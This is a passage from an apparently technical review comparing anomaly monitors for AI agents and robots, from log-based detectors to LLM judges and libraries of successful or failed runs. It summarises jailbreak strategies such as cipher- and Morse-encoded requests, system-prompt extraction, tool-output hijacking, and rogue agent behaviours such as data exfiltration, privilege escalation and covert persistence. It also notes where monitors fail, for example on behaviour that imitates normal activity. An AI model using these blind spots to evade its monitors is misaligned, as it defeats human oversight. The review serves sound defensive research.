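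Both misses were instances of an attack called process table, which opened a new connection to the victim every four seconds until the machine could start no more processes. Each process matched a normal one exactly, and only the number of processes was abnormal, so a monitor that compares one process at a time cannot detect the attack at any threshold. More generally, any monitor of this kind is less effective against behaviour that imitates normal activity.

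### Most log anomalies are new messages

A system log is the list of messages that software writes as it runs. Log messages resemble an agent's transcript more than system calls do because they contain words. Most detectors reduce each message to a template by removing variable details such as file names and numbers.

Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data*, examined logs from three supercomputers, Thunderbird, Spirit and BGL. They checked whether each anomaly was visible in the template, in the details or only in the surrounding messages. The template alone was enough to identify more than 99% of the anomalies in Thunderbird and Spirit and about 80% in BGL. In the part of the Thunderbird log they used, 99.9% of the anomalies shared one template.

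In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) reached a similar conclusion about six standard data sets. Most anomalies had little to do with the order of events, and simple techniques could detect most of them. Their published code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes a check that flags any type of event missing from a random 1% of the normal events. On BGL, it catches 99.95% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 0.11%. The check uses no examples of anomalies, so it does catch failures it has never seen, but these failures are easy to detect because nearly all of them involve event types missing from the normal sample.

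The same check catches only 36% of the anomalies in HDFS, a data set from a distributed file system. There, each item is a sequence of events, and the code also tries other ways of comparing sequences with normal ones:

| What the detector checks in HDFS | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New event types | 36% | 0.02% | 0.53 |
| Edit distance | 58% | 0.10% | 0.72 |
| Pairs of consecutive events | 80% | 0.24% | 0.85 |
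| Counts of each event type | 99% | 0.25% | 0.96 |

Counting events does better than edit distance, even though only edit distance takes their order into account. One likely reason is that HDFS is very repetitive, with only 666 different sets of counts among its 575,061 sequences. The result does not show that order is unimportant for agents. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) notes that the public data sets other than HDFS label individual log entries, so they leave out anomalies made up of ordinary entries in the wrong order.

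*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026), the newest comparison, covers four fast detectors and seven data sets. One detector only counts words or other terms that did not appear in its training data. When that training data contained no anomalies, its AUROC was nearly perfect on logs from the supercomputer Liberty. It did badly on LO2Token, a new data set of logs from a web service with deliberately triggered errors, because the messages that indicated errors also appeared in normal runs, though less often. A detector that measured distance to the nearest cluster of training data was generally the best on LO2Token, but no detector was best on all seven data sets.

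Clean training data mattered more than the choice of detector. Removing anomalies from it raised the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70, while the averages for the four detectors ranged only from 0.57 to 0.66. This suggests that the runs a monitor stores as examples of good agent behaviour are worth checking.

### Do deep models do better on logs?

Researchers report F1 scores above 0.9 for many deep-learning models that detect anomalies in logs, but some of these scores come from flawed tests. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, retested five such models on four data sets and concluded that log anomaly detection was not solved. They found that choosing training data at random, instead of taking the earliest part of the log, can let a model train on entries later than those it is tested on, which inflates its measured accuracy. Nyyssölä and colleagues found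 that random selection made little difference to their simple unsupervised detectors, though it helped a decision tree trained on labelled data.

*TriCalRAG* (2026) reports correcting a cruder error in its own evaluation of DeepLog, a neural network that learns to predict the next normal log event. DeepLog at first reached an F1 of 0.913 because the normal sequences in the test had also been in its training data. On separate data, it flagged 74% of the test sequences when only half were anomalous, so it must have raised false alarms on at least 48% of the normal ones.

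*Deep Learning or Classical Machine Learning?* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared three deep models with simple ones on five data sets, and a simple method came first on each. On Thunderbird, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an F1 score 0.06 higher than the deep model NeuralLog and trained 1,000 times faster. Repeated sequences partly explain the simple methods' success, since looking for exact copies worked about as well as the deep models on HDFS and Spirit. But after the researchers removed repeated sequences from HDFS, the simple methods still scored about 0.94, against 0.80 to 0.92 for the deep models.

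These simple classifiers learned from labelled anomalies as well as normal logs, and the study did not hold out whole kinds of anomaly from training. Its results therefore support using nearest neighbours to recognise familiar failures, but not unseen ones. Wittkopp and colleagues found the opposite ranking among detectors trained without labels. Their two deep models beat three older methods on every type of anomaly, and only the deep models reliably detected anomalies that depended on surrounding messages.

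Researchers now use large language models for this task too, but the tests remain limited. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) says that earlier studies of language models used few data sets and lacked thorough comparisons with traditional methods. Its own comparison is also limited, because it uses HDFS, BGL, Thunderbird and Spirit, whose anomalies are easy to detect. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) reports that nearly all published models do well on one type of log or in one organisation but fail on new log sources.

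### How similar are agents to these programs?

Flagging anything new works when a short period of records covers all normal behaviour. Four days were enough in Liao and Vemuri's test, since none of the 5,285 normal processes on the fifth day contained an unknown call. But agents produce free text, and almost every run contains a sentence, file name or command that no earlier run did, so the same rule would flag nearly all runs. Reducing each step to the name of a tool makes the vocabulary small again, but it can make deleting a test look like an ordinary edit.

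Agents also have a much wider range of actions than sendmail. Forrest and colleagues monitored privileged programs partly because such programs behave in limited, stable ways, whereas users change their habits. A general-purpose agent is probably more like a user. *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning* (2021) applied short-sequence lookup to the history of all the programs a computer had run. The method did poorly, as the researchers had expected, because neighbouring entries could be hours apart and followed little regular order. An agent that switches between email, code and web searches might leave a similar record.

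A library of exemplars goes out of date as tasks change. This happens even with ordinary software. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version. An agent's work can change with every request, so a good run on a new task may be further from the stored exemplars than a bad run on an old one.

The comparison works best for an agent with a few tools and one repetitive job, such as handling refunds. Its normal runs might fit in a small library, and a retry loop or an unusual tool would stand out. But neither Forrest's method nor Liao and Vemuri's uses the details of each call, such as which file a program opens. If an agent monitor also left out the recipient's address, the run that misdirected the customer file could exactly match a normal run.

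## How do monitors built from example failures do on failures left out of the examples?

Nobody seems to have published a test on language-model agents in which a monitor only measures distance to stored failures and the researchers leave whole kinds of failure out of the store. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, searched the literature up to September 2026 and audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' runs. The detectors include rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges, but none flags a run for being close to a stored failure. Only one evaluation used types of anomaly that were new to the detector, and that detector learned only from harmless runs. The search was not systematic, so it may have missed relevant work.

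The closest evidence comes from other monitors built at least partly from examples of failure: prompt filters, lists of rules, LLM judges and robot monitors.

### New variants of known attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to help with something it would normally refuse. It argues that no defence stops every jailbreak, so developers should watch for new ones and learn to block a whole class after seeing a few examples. A failure library relies on much the same assumption, that a few examples can be enough to catch others of the same kind. But a jailbreak prompt is simpler than an agent's run, and the models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

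The study used six attack strategies, each with a known form and a variant. One strategy encodes the harmful request. The defences learned from requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the variant used Morse code. Another strategy disguises the request as a table or computer program to complete, and its variant used a paragraph instead. A third fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and its variant used more examples.

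One example gives a defence little to learn from, so a language model first generated 1,000 look-alikes per strategy, each imitating the style of an observed attack but asking for something else. Peng and colleagues then compared five defences that used these look-alikes. The first fine-tuned a language model to classify prompts, the second wrote regular expressions (patterns of characters to block), and the third trained a simple classifier on embeddings. The fourth put the most similar attacks into a judge's prompt, and the fifth added protective text to the user's prompt.

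With one observed example per strategy, fine-tuning cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% on the known forms and 93.6% on the variants. If 500 of 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before, about 2 known attacks and 32 variants would still work. The defence generalised well, but its remaining failure rate was 16 times higher on variants. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their original rate, so the improvement did not come just from blocking more prompts.

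Regular expressions also did well on the known forms, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example, but they lost more effectiveness on the variants, as did the embedding classifier. The classifier's result suggests that nearest-exemplar monitors, which often use embeddings too, may have the same weakness. The evidence is indirect because the classifier learned a boundary between attacks and harmless prompts instead of measuring distances to stored attacks.

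Generating more look-alikes helped the fine-tuned classifier a lot. A nearest-exemplar monitor could also store look-alikes, and each would slightly widen the range of failures it catches. But Peng and colleagues never left a whole strategy out of the examples, so every variant in their test was closely related to one of them.

### Whole categories left out

Later work on prompts did leave out whole families of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects prompts that try to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The researchers trained it on three families of attack and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. On average, it caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks, and it raised no false alarms on about 1,000 harmless prompts per test.

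A detector trained on examples can therefore catch a family of attacks it has never seen. But all four families have the same goal, so under a coarser classification they would be variants of one kind of attack. The near-perfect scores may also mean these attacks are easy to tell from harmless prompts.

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on coding agents. Their benchmark has 9,429 runs and six categories of rogue behaviour:

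- data exfiltration, such as sending passwords to an outside server
- privilege escalation, where the agent gives itself access rights it should not have
- resource hijacking, such as mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers
- supply-chain attacks, such as installing a malicious package
- destructive actions, such as wiping a database
- covert persistence, where the agent leaves itself a hidden way back in

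Language models wrote these runs, starting from 127 patterns of real incidents. For each rogue run, the model was told which violation to commit and at which step, so the first bad step is known, which is rare in real incidents. Each rogue run has a matching clean run that completes the same task honestly. However, the runs are tidier than real ones.

The known step makes it possible to measure timing. Let $s_r$ be the first rogue step and $s_d$ the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm. The early intervention rate is

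$$\text{EIR}_k = \frac{\text{number of rogue runs with } s_r \le s_d \le s_r + k}{\text{number of rogue runs with any alarm}}$$

and Felicia and colleagues set $k$ to 3. Suppose an agent deletes a test at step 8 of 20. An alarm between steps 8 and 11 counts as early, and an alarm at step 15 is too late. An alarm at step 3 earns no credit either, because nothing had gone wrong yet. Recall treats all these alarms alike. The early intervention rate, for its part, ignores rogue runs that raise no alarm, so it has to be multiplied by recall to give the share of all rogue runs that the monitor catches in time.

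The main test used 216 new runs, half of them rogue, from incident templates that were not used to develop the monitors.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Share of rogue runs caught in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 847 rules | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 types of constraint | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| LLM judge | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Rules, with the judge for unclear steps | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |

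The 847 rules are regular expressions drawn from security catalogues. Their recall of 86% is only slightly above their false-alarm rate of 78%. Their timing was no better than chance, since an alarm at a random step would score 0.24. On average the first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong, because the rules also match ordinary code. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025), came close to the consensus of three human security engineers, which scored 0.92 on a different sample.

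The researchers knew all six categories when they built the monitors, so this mainly tests unseen variants. The rules seem to have worked poorly on the new templates. Their false-alarm rate was 19% on runs from the templates used in development and 78% on runs from the new ones. But the judge's false-alarm rate fell from 36% to 6%, so the two sets of runs must also differ in other ways.

The constraints better illustrate what happens with an unseen kind of failure. They forbid actions such as network calls to unapproved domains, and they caught no privilege escalation or resource hijacking. A failure library likewise misses a new kind of failure that falls outside every exemplar's ball.

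Felicia and colleagues also ran a test with a category left out, on 1,278 runs from the older templates. They removed the category's examples from the judge's prompt. The table gives the early intervention rate.

| Category left out | LLM judge | 847 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (average of all categories) | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Data exfiltration | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.56 | 0.21 |
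| Resource hijacking | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Supply-chain attack | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Destructive action | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Covert persistence | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Average change | −0.02 | −0.07 |

They conclude that the judge generalises well across categories and that the rules are brittle. The test of the rules is weak because nobody rewrote them without the left-out category. When the monitor was tested on supply-chain attacks, it still used any rules those attacks had inspired.

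The figures for the rules are also hard to explain, because the overall rate is 0.26 but the highest rate for any of the six categories is 0.24. If the rules stay the same, the overall rate is a weighted average of the six, so they cannot all be below it. The same problem arises if each row gives the rate for the other five categories. Something besides the category must have differed, perhaps the sample of runs. The two categories with the largest drops here, supply-chain attacks and covert persistence, are also the two where the rules had their best timing in the main test (0.31 each).

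The judge's result is more informative, because its examples did change. But its prompt also listed the categories, and the researchers describe removing only the examples, so the judge may still have had a description of the left-out category. Its original training data probably also included material on hidden backdoors and cryptocurrency mining. And because the early intervention rate counts only runs that raised an alarm, the judge could have missed many more supply-chain attacks without its score changing. The test shows that the judge's timing hardly depended on having examples of the category, but not whether its recall fell without them.

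### New domains and new tasks

In other tests, the kinds of failure stay roughly the same but the agent's work changes. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to detect anomalous runs and identify the first bad step. Their data contains more than 60,000 runs, and a language model inserted an error into half of them. The three types of error are failing the task, wasting steps (in a loop, for example), and carrying on when the task is impossible or already finished.

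For the transfer test, the model was trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web navigation, then tested on embodied tasks, in which the agent acts in a simulated physical environment. To locate a failure correctly, the model had to name the exact step and roughly match its content.

| Training data | Detection (F1) | Correct location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 70.9% | 11.5% |
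| The four other domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| All five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Detection transferred almost completely to the held-out domain, but locating the error did not. This is good evidence that a monitor can recognise familiar failures in an unfamiliar domain, although the researchers held out only one. All three types of error occur in every domain, so the test does not cover unseen types. The researchers also used the same procedure to insert errors in every domain, so the model may have learned to spot signs of that procedure as well as the errors.

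Abbasi and colleagues found no transfer when the source of the data also changed. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. Both include agents hijacked by instructions hidden in a tool's output, such as an email telling the agent to send money to a stranger. The detectors' AUROC on AgentDojo was between 0.47 and 0.52, about chance. One of these designs reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. That design probably relied on surface details, since fixed attack phrases or the generator's templates separate good runs from bad ones within each benchmark.

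An LLM judge trained on neither benchmark reached 0.930. It checks whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, which applies equally well to both benchmarks. Training on thousands of hijacked agents did not help the trained detectors recognise hijacking on the other benchmark. However, the tools, agents, attacks and definition of a successful attack all differed between the benchmarks, and about 70% of the test runs used no tool from the training data.

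The closest test of stored exemplars comes from robotics. *SAFE* (2025) concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The paper's own method trains a small neural network on the model's internal activations to predict failure. For comparison, the researchers also stored the activations from successful and failed runs and scored each new step by

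$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}})$$

where $e_t$ is the activation vector at step $t$, and $E_{\text{succ}}$ and $E_{\text{fail}}$ are the stored vectors from successes and failures. In the nearest-neighbour versions, $d$ is the average distance to the $k$ closest stored vectors. If a step is 0.7 from the successes and 0.4 from the failures, its score is 0.3. The highest score in a run becomes the score of the whole run. This combines a nearest-exemplar monitor with a distance-from-success monitor, though it compares single steps and ignores their order.

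The researchers kept some tasks, usually three out of ten, out of the stored examples. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from the centre of a group, adjusted for how widely the group spreads in each direction.

| Method | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
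| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| SAFE, network with memory of earlier steps | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| SAFE, network that scores each step separately | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

An average AUROC of 0.74 on tasks with no stored examples is encouraging for such a simple method, but results varied a lot between robot models. With cosine distance, the AUROC was slightly higher on unseen tasks than on seen ones for one model (0.69 versus 0.67) but much lower for another (0.71 versus 0.90).

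The paper attributes the transfer to a "failure zone", a region where failing runs from different tasks gathered in a plot of one model's activations. A library can catch failures outside its own examples when failures cluster this way. But the failures the paper describes, such as missed grasps and dropped objects, can happen in almost any task that involves picking things up. The test left out tasks, not kinds of failure, so most of the failures on unseen tasks probably resembled stored ones. The results also don't include distance to failures alone, so it is unclear how much the stored failures contributed.

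*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for OpenVLA, the robot model whose score rose slightly in *SAFE*. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of good runs that the monitor passes, so chance is 0.5. Nearest neighbours with cosine distance scored 0.76 on seen tasks and 0.64 on unseen ones. The two papers' results may differ because balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, falls when a new task shifts all the distances and leaves the threshold in the wrong place. The *Hide-and-Seek* result also varied considerably between random seeds.

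Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built a monitor that learns from camera images of successful and failed runs and predicts the risk of a robot's next actions before the robot carries them out. When they trained it on seven tasks and tested it on three others, its balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 in their main test, where it had seen every task. A rival method that learned only from successes reached 0.66 on the unseen tasks. That 0.02 difference is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so learning from failures gave no clear advantage on unseen tasks. The scores on these tasks may also be too high, because the researchers used runs from them to set the thresholds. An operator would need to collect successful runs of each new task before relying on the monitor.

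ReAP transferred somewhat better to a new robot model doing familiar tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82 when it was trained on another model's runs, compared with 0.87 when it was trained on the model's own. With the two models swapped, it was 0.68 compared with 0.77.

### Is the distance, the representation or the examples to blame?

The table from *SAFE* isolates the effect of the comparison method fairly well, because every row uses the same robot models and the same split of tasks. The five methods are within 0.02 of each other on seen tasks but range from 0.67 to 0.78 on unseen tasks, so the choice of distance mattered little until the tasks were new. Between seen and unseen tasks, the best fixed distance lost 0.07, while the two networks trained on the activations lost 0.05 and 0.03, so some of the loss probably comes from using a fixed distance.

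Changing the distance does not always help. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested surveillance-video detectors that store normal frames and flag whatever is far from them. When the test video came from a different dataset, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.51 for the nearest-neighbour detector and from 0.70 to 0.50 with Mahalanobis distance. The paper attributes the drop to the representation, which it says captures what a particular scene looks like. That is plausible, but the stored frames also came from different scenes than the test video. The experiment changed only the distance, so it cannot separate the effect of the representation from that of the stored examples.

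ReAP provides better evidence on representation. General-purpose image features grouped the robot's camera frames mainly by task, so a success and a failure at the same task looked alike. Features trained to recognise failure put failures from different tasks closer together. They also raised a combined score for accuracy and early warning from 0.64 to 0.67. But that score comparison used familiar tasks, so it does not show how much these features help with new tasks.

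A representation can also fail because it can't handle new inputs sensibly. Some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested identify tools by name, so they have no training on unfamiliar tools. When fewer than about half of the tool calls in the test used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely removed the reversal, without any new examples of failure. A monitor that computes edit distance between tool names has a similar weakness, because a new tool matches nothing in the library, whether the agent uses it well or badly.

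*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the examples by keeping SAFE's approach and adding runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions. The researchers used DTW to discard candidate runs too similar to those already chosen. The extra runs improved detection under changed conditions in all four settings. The largest gain was from 0.59 to 0.80 on their version of AUROC. This version gives a monitor that always raises an alarm a score of 0, not 0.5, so the gains are informative but the scores are not comparable with those from other studies.

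Better examples did not always produce a good monitor. On a physical robot, the extra runs raised one model's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run would have scored 0.73. These runs varied the task conditions, but new kinds of failure were not deliberately added. Adding examples from another agent can also make a monitor less accurate. *TripletAD* tested error detection in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and every method was less accurate when trained on pooled runs from two agents than when a separate detector was trained for each.

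All three causes therefore matter in some settings, but these studies cannot show which would matter most for an unseen kind of failure, because their losses are not comparable. The drop of 0.02 in *StepShield* is in the timing of alarms, the drop of 0.07 in *SAFE* is in the ranking of runs, and the drop of less than one percentage point in *TrajAD* is in F1 on a single domain. The studies also cannot settle whether an LLM judge beats a nearest-exemplar monitor on unseen kinds of failure, because *StepShield*, which left out categories of failure, tested no monitor that measures distance to stored runs, and the robot studies, which did test such monitors, left out only tasks.

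## Does comparing runs with successful ones catch more?

A distance-from-success monitor flags whatever is unlike the successful runs in its library, so it can catch a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. On agents it does better than chance, but how much better depends on what it measures and on the agent. Nobody seems to have compared a library of successes with a library of failures on the same agent runs, so any ranking of the two is indirect.

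### The arguments for and against storing successes

Successful runs are easier to collect than labelled failures. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* notes that successful runs are a by-product of normal work, while an expert may need hours to find what went wrong in one long run. For many tasks, a program can also confirm success, for example by running tests.

The other argument, made by Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, is that a detector trained on labelled harms may generalise poorly because new jailbreaks and categories of harm keep appearing. They built detectors from safe data alone, though these check a language model's inputs, not agent runs. One reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.97 for a simple classifier also trained on unsafe examples. The gap was wider on the other five models,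 so good labels improve detection when they are available.

The objection to such a monitor is that it measures how unfamiliar a run is rather than how harmful. It therefore flags legitimate runs that do something new and overlooks failures made up of ordinary steps, such as the attack that Liao and Vemuri's monitor missed.

### Distance from the average success

The most detailed test on agents is in Naagarajan and Streif's *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). They studied silent failures, where the agent doesn't finish its task but nothing crashes and its last message reads well. Their agent, the small 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, handled requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, with another language model playing the customer. A run counted as a success if the database ended up in the right state.

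Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. In 530 of the 596 failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still achievable, often after transferring the customer to a human.

The monitor learned from the 64 successes only. Let $h_t$ be the agent's internal activations just before step $t$, a list of $d$ numbers. The monitor computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number over all the steps of the successful runs, then scores a new step by

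$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

$z_t$ is a step's distance from the average successful step, measured in standard deviations. A run's score is its highest $z_t$. When Naagarajan and Streif scored a successful run, they first removed it from the averages, because otherwise successful runs would look closer to the average than they really are.

They compared this score with several others:

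| What the monitor measures | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Distance of activations from the average success | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Moves between tools that no successful run made | 0.619 |
| Distance of the text embedding from the average success | 0.551 |
| Verdict of an LLM judge | 0.433 |

Activations scored highest, but counting steps came within 0.07 AUROC without using a model. Part of the activation score reflects transcript length, and its AUROC fell to 0.679 after the researchers removed what length could predict. Length is an unreliable guide because failed runs were longer than successful ones for the airline (an AUROC of 0.740) but slightly shorter for the shop (0.456).

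The score based on moves between tools resembles Forrest's lookup of system calls, since it mainly counts pairs of consecutive tools that never occur in successful runs. It did poorly here, probably because an agent that gives up early makes few unusual moves. Looking for loops had a similar problem, since only 27% of failed runs repeated a tool call or a move between tools, compared with 14% of successful ones.

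The judge, Mistral Small 24B, called 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers ranked runs by the probability it gave to a failure verdict. The judge could not see the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. This result is therefore weak evidence about stronger judges or judges that can inspect the database. But Naagarajan and Streif cite a wider test, Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), in which no combination of five judges and five kinds of prompt exceeded 0.65 on a similar benchmark.

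### How well does this result hold up?

The monitor had no examples of failure, so every kind of failure it caught was new to it. But in most of the failures the agent gave up, so the result is weaker evidence about unseen kinds of failure in general.

Failures with no surface sign were harder to detect. Naagarajan and Streif excluded every run in which a tool returned an error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes from a partly different set of runs. On these, activations had an AUROC of 0.624, and the text embedding had an AUROC of 0.582, which was not clearly better than chance. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer, activations scored between 0.63 and 0.81 depending on the model.

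The text score also depended on which model played the customer, even though it is computed only from the agent's side of the conversation. Its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with a smaller open model. The activation score's AUROC barely changed (0.781 and 0.810). These figures are imprecise because the two sets had only 21 and 13 successes, but the large drop for the text score suggests that a text monitor tested on simulated customers may behave quite differently with real ones.

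Labelled failures barely improved detection on an earlier set of 165 runs. Adding the activation, text and tool-error scores with equal weight gave an AUROC of 0.859, and using labels to choose the weights raised it only to 0.862. A classifier trained on labelled activations scored 0.793, which was worse than measuring distance from the average success (0.842).

These results are only limited evidence against failure libraries, because neither comparison measured distance to stored failures. In the first, labels could only change the weights of three existing scores. In the second, the classifier had 21 successes, so it was unlikely to learn a good boundary in 4,096 dimensions, and Naagarajan and Streif say that more labelled successes could reverse the result.

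On the same 165 runs, with thresholds that allowed 10% false alarms, the activation and text scores both caught 62 of the 144 failures and both missed 36. The activation score caught 18 that the text score missed, mostly normal-looking tool calls with invented details, such as the order number #W0000000. The other 28 were caught only by the text score and were mostly short runs in which the agent handed the customer over almost immediately.

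Flagging a run when either score was high would have caught 75% of the failures, but with up to twice as many false alarms. The text score alone caught 79% when its threshold allowed 20% false alarms, so combining the two alarms had no clear advantage. Adding the scores together caught 63% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, if one run in 20 failed, three out of four alarms would be false.

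### A centre is not a neighbour

Naagarajan and Streif measured distance to the average of all successful steps, not to the nearest one. Their result supports the idea of measuring distance from success, but they didn't test nearest-neighbour comparison.

As with averaged failures, the average of several kinds of success may resemble none of them. Suppose half the successful steps lie at 2 on some scale and half at 8. A bad step at 5 equals the average but is 3 away from the nearest success, so only a nearest-neighbour monitor could flag it.

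Chen and colleagues tried a method between comparing with the nearest exemplar and measuring distance to a single centre (Mahalanobis distance). They sorted safe inputs into clusters and measured the distance from a new input to the centre of the nearest cluster. This scored higher than Mahalanobis distance on five of six models, for example 0.937 against 0.913 on Llama 3 8B, but lower on the sixth, Gemma 4 26B (0.856 against 0.901). The two methods also used different features, so clustering may not explain the difference.

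An average of successful runs needs few examples. In the 165-run set, the AUROC for activations stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 when Naagarajan and Streif reduced the reference from 21 successful runs to five. A nearest-neighbour monitor with five stored runs would probably raise many false alarms, because most good runs would have no close match.

Averaging also reduces the effect of mistakes in the library. When the researchers added failures until they made up 30% of the reference runs, the AUROC for activations barely changed. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so adding the run barely shifts the average. For the text score, which uses one embedding per run, the AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753. A monitor that compares whole runs with their nearest neighbour could do worse, since one stored failure labelled as a success would make the monitor miss every later failure that resembled it.

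### Unusual in general, or unusual for this task?

A run can look like a typical success and still be wrong for its task. Booking a flight is normal for an airline agent, but not when the customer asked for a refund. A monitor cannot detect this kind of error if it compares runs with successful ones without taking the task into account.

Advani provides some evidence that it matters. The best of three standard detectors on ready-made embeddings reached an F1 of 0.69. The other two scored 0.55 and 0.53, and fewer than half of the runs they flagged were bad, about the same share as among runs picked at random.

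Advani's own model, Trajectory Guard, was trained on 5,752 good runs. One network reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers, and a second rebuilds the steps from those numbers. Because the two were trained only on good runs, they should rebuild an unusual run badly. A third network also turns the task into 128 numbers, and training moves these closer to the numbers for the matching run and further from those for other runs.

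The complete model reached an F1 of 0.88 on one test set and 0.94 on the other. On validation data, rebuilding alone scored 0.75, task comparison alone scored 0.82, and the two together scored 0.92. Knowing the task helped a lot, at least on these failures.

However, the failures were synthetic. GPT-5 took good runs and inserted one to three wrong steps, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a customer's request to a phone company. Each failure so contained at least one step that did not belong, which is what this type of monitor is best at detecting. The added steps also made the bad runs longer, and Advani did not report how well length alone would have detected them. Advani also used synthetic failures to choose the threshold.

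The model's recall was 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside sets of failures. Neither set contained successful runs, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured. A monitor that flagged every run from an unfamiliar source would have had a recall of 1.

### Modelling how successful runs unfold

Another way to define normal is by how each step follows from the ones before it. The method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, called OAT, represents each step by a language model's activations, averaged over the step's words. It draws a smooth curve through these points, from the task to the final step. A small neural network then learns, from successful runs only, how changes along the curve should move a hidden state, and it rebuilds each step from that state. If $h_t$ is the real step and $\hat{h}_t$ the rebuilt one, the step's anomaly score is

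$$e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert_2^2$$

so a step scores high if it does not continue the run in the way successful runs usually continue.

The researchers trained OAT on about 80% of 103 successful runs of a tool-using agent, then tested it on 88 failed runs in which they had marked the steps that contributed to the failure. OAT's AUROC for picking out those steps was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a standard anomaly detector that scored each step separately, and 0.52 for GPT-5. Modelling the order of steps therefore helped slightly.

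OAT's F1 was much higher than GPT-5's (0.44 against 0.18), but flagging every step of every run would have scored roughly 0.35. GPT-5 seems to have scored low mainly because it flagged too few steps.

On Who&When, a benchmark of failures by teams of agents, OAT's AUROC was 0.76 and GPT-5's was 0.58. This is encouraging because OAT had trained on different tasks, different agents and a different underlying model. But the researchers first adjusted the new runs' activations to match the statistics of the training runs, which requires a batch of runs from the new setting.

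OAT has an easier task than a monitor because it is given runs already known to have failed. Its threshold flags about 20% of the steps in successful runs. Those runs had about seven steps each, so if false flags were independent, around 80% of successful runs would contain at least one. A monitor would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more failures.

The paper also warns that not every error looks anomalous. In some of its examples, OAT missed the step that caused the failure but flagged a later one where the agent described the problem.

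### An elastic distance to successful runs

In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) ran the most direct test of an elastic distance to stored runs, using robots. They stored successful demonstrations of tasks such as setting a table and sorting waste, tracked each object's path on camera, and compared new paths with the stored ones. The test covered six tasks, with failures such as dropped objects, swapped items and a misplaced cup.

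One of their baselines used soft-DTW. In each cell of its table, ordinary DTW takes the smallest of three values, here called $a$, $b$ and $c$, and so keeps only the cheapest alignment. Soft-DTW replaces that minimum with a soft minimum, which lets other good alignments contribute:

$$-\gamma \log\left(e^{-a/\gamma} + e^{-b/\gamma} + e^{-c/\gamma}\right)$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 0, this is almost the ordinary minimum. The monitor finds the smallest soft-DTW distance from the new path $P$ to any path $V$ in the set of successes $G$, then standardises it:

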